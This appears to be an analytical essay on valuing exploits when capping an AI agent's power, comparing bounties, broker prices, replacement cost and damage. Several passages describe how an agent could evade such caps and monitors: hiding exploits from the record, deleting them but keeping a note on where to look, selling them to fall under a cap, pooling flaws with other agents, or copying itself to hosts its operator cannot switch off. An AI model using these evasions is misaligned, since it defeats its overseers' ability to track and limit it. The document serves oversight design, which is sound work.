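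## Putting exploits into a monetary measure of an AI agent's power

A designer who wants a single monetary total for an agent's power has to choose whether to value an exploit by its sale price, its production cost or the damage it could do, and these can differ greatly. Lawmakers and researchers already use money to define how dangerous an AI system is or to limit what an agent may do, but they had contracts, budgets and losses in mind, and an exploit doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

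### Where money already stands for power or danger

California law measures the danger of AI models partly by the damage they could cause. The act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack, theft or extortion that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The price of the exploits used does not affect whether an incident meets the property threshold. The Bitget loss of $387.5 million would have fallen short of that threshold even if an AI system had caused it alone, whereas NotPetya's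 $10 billion would have exceeded it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) treats money as a means of control. It argues that any agent with goals needs resources, so whoever controls its resources has leverage over its actions. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses money to define a level of autonomy that an agent reaches when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Even then, the agent depends on a particular host or account, and shutting down the host can disable it however much money it has.

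An agent that can use an exploit to take over other people's machines may get computing power without paying for it, in which case a spending limit would no longer cap how much it has. It may also be able to copy itself to a host that its operator cannot switch off.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for budget ceilings. It ranks economic actions by risk, from small pre-approved tasks up to an agent modifying itself, and raises the ceiling with each level. Agents qualify for a level through tests of whether they obey constraints, resist false information and behave well under pressure in ethical dilemmas. An agent's worst result determines its level, and its scores decay exponentially until it is tested again.

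Baxi proves that an agent's financial exposure never exceeds its ceiling. The proof is short because "exposure" means the total penalties in the agent's active contracts, and the system enforces a ceiling on that total. The agent in the opening case signs no contract when it finds a browser flaw, so its exposure stays the same.

Enforcing any ceiling requires a way to measure what it limits. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft limits, which tell the agent how much it has left, from hard limits, under which an outside monitor tracks consumption and halts the agent. Even hard limits are imperfect, because the monitor can measure how much text a model call used only after the call ends. Ethereum developers are discussing an early draft of spending caps and expiry dates for wallets that agents use, according to Digital Money Box's *Ethereum Proposal Targets Safer AI-Agent Wallets With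 Asset-Level Spending Limits*. Such tools can measure text and payments, but not what an agent learned while it worked.

### Four conditions for an exchange rate

Money is a natural unit for power because it helps with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point about money, energy and computing power, but notes that "any goal" is an idealisation. An exploit helps with fewer goals, so adding it to cash requires an exchange rate between them.

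A usable rate for converting exploits into money should meet four conditions. An exploit should have one price at any given time. Its holder should be able to sell it and to buy an equivalent one. The rate should be fairly stable. Several exploits should together be worth the sum of their separate prices. Server time at $2 an hour meets all four conditions well enough.

Exploits can have several prices even when there is only one buyer. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome chain and a bonus of up to $250,128 if the chain gets past MiraclePtr, one of the browser's memory defences. Two agents could take over the same computers, but one could earn twice as much because its chain taught Google more about that defence. Other price differences reflect ability. For a zero-click chain against the security chip in its Pixel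 phones, Google offers $1.5 million if the attacker's access persists and $750,000 if it does not.

Selling an exploit can take months, and buying one may be impossible. Crowdfense offers finders $300,000 for a Firefox exploit chain, but an agent with $300,000 could not expect to buy one at that price from a trade that mostly supplies governments. The agent could pay for a search instead, but the search might fail.

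Selling an exploit also does not use it up. If the agent sells its server time for $2,000, it loses the hours and its total stays at $12,000. If it sells a Firefox exploit exclusively for $300,000, it has the money and still knows the flaw. If an overseer then removes the exploit from the account, the total is $312,000, the same as before the sale, although the agent has gained cash and can still attack. If the overseer leaves it in, the total is $612,000, which includes the price of a second sale that the agent has promised not to make.

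**Stability.** SecurityWeek reports that in 2026 Google cut some rewards for individual Chrome bugs to a tenth of their former level but kept the reward for a full chain at up to $250,000. It also phased out bonuses for certain kinds of flaw after a surge in AI-driven submissions. If an agent had held $100,000 worth of the bugs whose rewards fell to a tenth, they would have been worth $10,000 at the new rates. The cut did carry some information, since other people probably know about bugs that AI tools find easily. But, as with Apple's cut for macOS flaws, the agent's abilities would have stayed the same.

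**Additivity.** Flaws that achieve little separately can be powerful together. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026, the researcher Orange Tsai combined four logic bugs to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Edge, Windows 11 and AI Tools Fall at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the AI model GPT-6 Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

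Suppose flaws A and B each take over the part of a browser that draws pages, and flaw C escapes the sandbox. A vendor pays $10,000 for any of them alone and $250,000 for a full chain.

| Flaws the agent knows | Sum of separate prices | What the vendor would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A and C | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| A, B and C | $30,000 | $260,000 |

Learning C adds $10,000 to an agent's account if the agent knows nothing else, and $240,000 if it already knows A. An overseer would therefore need to price combinations of flaws, and 20 flaws have more than a million combinations. Most of these would be useless, but someone would still have to identify the useful ones.

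Brokers' prices for single links in an exploit chain do not solve the problem. SecurityWeek reports that Crowdfense offers hundreds of thousands of dollars for sandbox escapes alone, probably because the broker or its customers already have the other links or expect to get them. If so, the price depends on the buyer's collection and doesn't measure how much power the link gives an agent with a different collection.

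Two agents can also split an exploit chain. If one has $12,000 and knows A, and the other has $12,000 and knows C, each agent's account totals $22,000, but together they can take over the browser. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, warn more generally that groups of agents with complementary skills may do things that no member could do alone. They suggest watching for tasks that only the group can solve. Baxi's scheme prevents agents from pooling permissions by giving a chain of cooperating agents only the permissions of its weakest member, but the agents can still pool their knowledge of flaws.

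A designer could handle multiple and changing prices by choosing one price list and one date. Non-additive prices are a harder problem, because the sum of the individual exploits' prices can stay far below a cap while the agent, or a group of agents, completes an exploit chain.

### One Chrome exploit, five values

To see how much the choice of value matters, suppose that the browser in the opening case is Chrome on desktop computers and that the agent has a complete chain. Chrome is the best example because recent figures exist for a reward, a broker's offer and the cost of building a chain. The agent's other assets are still worth $12,000, and its overseer has set a cap of $1 million.

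| How the overseer values the exploit | Value | Agent's total | Above the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | $12,000 | No |
| Replacement cost | $40,000 | $52,000 | No |
| Bounty | $250,000 | $262,000 | No |
| Broker's list price | $1.5 million | $1.512 million | Yes |
| Possible damage | $250,000 to $1 billion | $262,000 to about $1 billion | Depends on the number of victims |

Zero is the easiest value to record and the hardest to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a simple mathematical result about options. If an agent gains new courses of action, and its old ones stay available at the same value and no extra cost, the best result it can expect cannot get worse:

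If Π₁ ⊆ Π₂, then the maximum of V over Π₂ is at least the maximum of V over Π₁.

Here Π₁ is the set of plans open to the agent before the discovery, Π₂ is the set afterwards, and V is how well a plan serves the agent's goal. (Strictly, the result concerns the least upper bound, since a best plan may not exist.) Knowing the flaw adds plans and normally removes none. The result shows that learning of a flaw should not lower the measured value of the agent's options unless the knowledge brings new disadvantages or provokes a response. It does not show that the exploit is worth anything to the agent, which might have no use for the added plans.

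The replacement cost is what XBOW spent on model use for its Chrome chain, and a less experienced agent would need more.

Only the list price clearly puts the agent above the cap. If brokers pay finders 30 to 70 percent of the list price, the agent could expect $450,000 to $1.05 million, for a total of $462,000 to $1.062 million, and whether it exceeds the cap depends on how well it bargains. Even at the list price, a Firefox chain would give it a total of $312,000, well under the cap. Some difference is reasonable because Chrome has more users, but an agent that could take over every Firefox user's computer would still pass the test.

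The damage figure has to come from assumptions. Suppose each takeover costs the victim $1,000. The single agent in the earlier sharing example broke into 250 machines before the fix, so the damage would be $250,000. The agent's total would pass the cap at the 989th machine. At a million machines, the damage would reach $1 billion, which is California's property threshold.

Multiplying the larger figure by the chance that the agent attacks gives a sensible estimate of risk but a poor measure of power. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, a possible loss of $1 billion becomes an expected loss of $100,000. But an agent that could attack a million machines has that power even if it almost certainly won't use it.

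The nonzero values range from $40,000 to $1 billion, a factor of 25,000. They measure different things, so no reasonable adjustment for exclusivity or shelf life would reconcile them. A designer has to decide what to measure before looking up any price.

### What a penalty would encourage

The choice of value also affects what the agent does if the overseer rewards or penalises the agent based on that value. Suppose a designer trains an agent to maximise a score in dollars. The score includes the agent's earnings, minus a monthly deduction of 10 percent of the recorded value of any exploit it holds. The agent can reduce this deduction by reporting the flaw, selling the exploit, leaving it unrecorded, or deleting it and relying on finding it again.

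The designer wants the agent to report the exploit. If the overseer uses the list price, a report that earns the full bounty eventually reduces the agent's total from $1.512 million to $262,000. If the overseer values exploits at zero, the same report raises the total from $12,000 to $262,000, because the bounty counts as cash. A strict cap on cash would therefore discourage the agent from claiming the bounty. Paying the bounty to the operator instead removes that problem.

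Slow repairs create another problem. Chrome's developers took a median of up to 26 days to fix reports that credited an AI system. Over 26 days, the penalty on a $1.5 million entry would come to $130,000, more than half the bounty. If a vendor took 100 days, the agent would lose $500,000, twice the bounty, even though it had reported the flaw at once. The penalty should therefore stop when the agent submits a complete report. The exploit should stay in the account until users have the fix, since the agent can still use it.

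A cap can also encourage an agent to sell exploits. If selling an exploit removes it from the account, an agent with a total of $1.512 million could get under a $1 million cap by selling the exploit chain for $900,000. Its total would fall to $912,000, but both the buyer and the agent would be able to use the chain to attack. If the chain were instead valued at $1 billion for the damage it could do, the agent would have even more reason to sell it cheaply. Keeping an exploit in the account after a sale would fix this, because selling would then only add cash to the total.

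Whether the agent records the exploit depends on the penalty for hiding it and the chance of getting caught. Suppose an overseer discovers 5 percent of hidden exploits and deducts $1 million from the score for each. Hiding one then lowers the score by $50,000 on average. The table compares that $50,000 with one month's penalty for holding a recorded exploit. It also shows how long an exploit must sit idle before keeping it costs more than deleting it and spending $40,000 to build another when needed.

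| Recorded value | Penalty for one month | Better for the agent | Deleting is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (replacement cost) | $4,000 | Record it | 10 months |
| $250,000 (bounty) | $25,000 | Record it | 48 days |
| $1.5 million (list price) | $150,000 | Hide it | 8 days |
| $1 billion (possible damage) | $100 million | Hide it | 17 minutes |

The higher the value assigned to an exploit, the more reason the agent has to conceal it. To remove that reason, the deduction for hiding an exploit would have to be more than 20 times the penalty the agent avoids by hiding it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, and recommend hidden triggers that change, like those in a financial audit. Such triggers would make it harder for an agent to collect exploits worth exactly $999,000, but they would not help with an exploit that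 never appeared in the records.

If an agent deletes an exploit, the overseer has a chance to notice and stop a new search. But the flaw stays open for anyone else who finds it, and the second search may be much easier than the first. Pesoli and colleagues point out that knowing the affected component or the type of flaw simplifies the search. An agent could delete its exploit, keep a one-line note about where to look, and retain most of its advantage. It could also collect crashes without testing whether they are exploitable, so that it never has an exploit to record.

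Of these responses, only reporting reduces what everyone can do with the flaw. Deleting the exploit delays its use if the agent deletes its notes too. Selling or hiding it leaves the overseer worse off than having no penalty would. The overseer might also be worse off after a fifth, unintended response, in which an agent hired to test software stops looking for flaws because finding them lowers its score.

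### Measures without prices

An overseer can instead count the systems an exploit opens. This avoids one failure of additivity, because each machine counts only once. If an agent has two exploits that open the same million computers, its reach is a million, whereas adding list prices would double its measured power. To count reach, the overseer needs to know which software versions are vulnerable, how many owners have patched, whether the agent has every exploit in the chain, and which networks it can connect to. This count is closer than a price to what Dowding calls ableness.

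Measuring reach alone would have missed the Bitget flaw, which opened one company's system. An overseer therefore also needs to record the kind of system, such as hospitals, power stations, home routers or exchanges that hold customers' money. It is better to list these separately, because combining them into one number would again require an exchange rate, such as how many home routers equal a hospital.

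The American government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process weighs such considerations without adding them up. Officials are supposed to disclose a flaw when the interest in fixing it exceeds the interest in exploiting it. According to Clary, they have to ask how often others rediscover flaws, how soon that risk becomes intolerable, how much labour disclosure would waste and what secrets it would reveal. They must also judge how many citizens and businesses the flaw puts at risk. Clary quotes two former practitioners, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who thought the process "ill-equipped to resolve these questions".

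Clary argued in 2017 that the long lifespans RAND found for flaws might justify keeping most of them secret, because a rival was unlikely to find the same flaw soon. The shorter lifespans of 2026 weaken that argument. The abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as AI models find flaws faster.

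For most AI agents, the choice between exploiting a flaw and getting it fixed is easy. An agent that tests web applications has no legitimate reason to exploit a browser, so it should always report a browser flaw it finds. The process is a useful model only for agents that work for someone entitled to use exploits.

M* leaves out the capacity to find new exploits, which capability thresholds such as OpenAI's "Critical" level cover. To assess GPT-6 Astra against that level, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It used recent flaws because the model might have seen older ones in training. During the test, Astra found two zero-days that nobody had planted and used them in a chain. OpenAI is reporting both to the maintainers. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra built an exploit chain that took over a computer when its browser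 opened a file.

Without anyone putting a price on these results, OpenAI responded to them by delaying parts of the model's development and release, adding monitoring, and restricting access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Such a threshold is limited because it applies to a model rather than to an agent. Two agents running Astra have the same rating even if one has an exploit chain for Chrome and the other has no internet connection, and the rating does not change when either finds a flaw.

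An American executive order of June 2026 takes a similar approach. Officials must develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just under the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

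Another option is to measure what an agent takes beyond what its task requires. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading models routine jobs on a simulated Linux computer and compared the permissions and resources each one took with the minimum it needed. For example, a model told to create a user account that can only read certain files would exceed its task if it also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine.

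Across 2,800 tasks, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between zero and about 5 percent. AI judges did the scoring and tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results against human labels. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the method detected the power-seeking every time.

SysAdmin measures an inclination, so a powerful agent that stays within its task scores zero. The comparison with a minimum could still be useful for exploits. The agent in the opening case needs to know about flaws in web applications. It may find a browser flaw by accident. But if it spends two days turning that flaw into a working exploit and saves it, the agent has gone beyond its task, whether the exploit would sell for $10,000 or $1 million.

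### Price as a lower bound or an alarm

An overseer can still use a price as a lower bound on the agent's power. If a buyer makes the agent a firm offer of $300,000 and nothing prevents the agent from accepting, it can get at least that much for its exploit and so command at least $312,000 in total. A total above the cap shows that the agent has breached it, but a total below the cap doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the exploit may do far more than the offer reflects. A list price is weaker evidence than a firm offer, since the broker may reject the exploit or pay less.

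A price used as an alarm can be even less precise. An overseer could require a person to review any exploit of a kind for which a broker advertises $100,000 or more. On Crowdfense's list, that would cover Chrome and Firefox chains, exploits that give full control of a Windows computer, and remote attacks on Cisco or Fortinet equipment. It would miss exploits for home routers, listed at $50,000, and any flaw in a system that brokers do not list, such as Bitget's, so the alarm would need a second trigger based on how many systems the exploit opens or how much money they control.

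There is also a good case for not using prices at all. A total under the cap looks like evidence of safety, and a busy overseer will tend to treat it that way even if told not to. Valuing exploits also requires a register of unpatched flaws, which would be worth stealing. The Shadow Brokers obtained such a collection from the National Security Agency, and a manager at a defence contractor stole another from his employer. A register that records only the product, the type of exploit and the date would be less useful to a thief, but it would still show where to look. Listing exploits beside cash and server time in an agent's account may also make selling one look like any other sale.

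These objections seem decisive for ordinary agents. Such agents have no reason to keep a working exploit, so requiring them to report what they find and keep nothing is more useful than pricing exploits, though an overseer still has to catch violations. Prices are more useful where a government or security company allows an agent to hold exploits. If the listed value of such an agent's collection rises from $2 million to $9 million in a week, someone should find out why, even though neither figure measures what the agent could do with the exploits.
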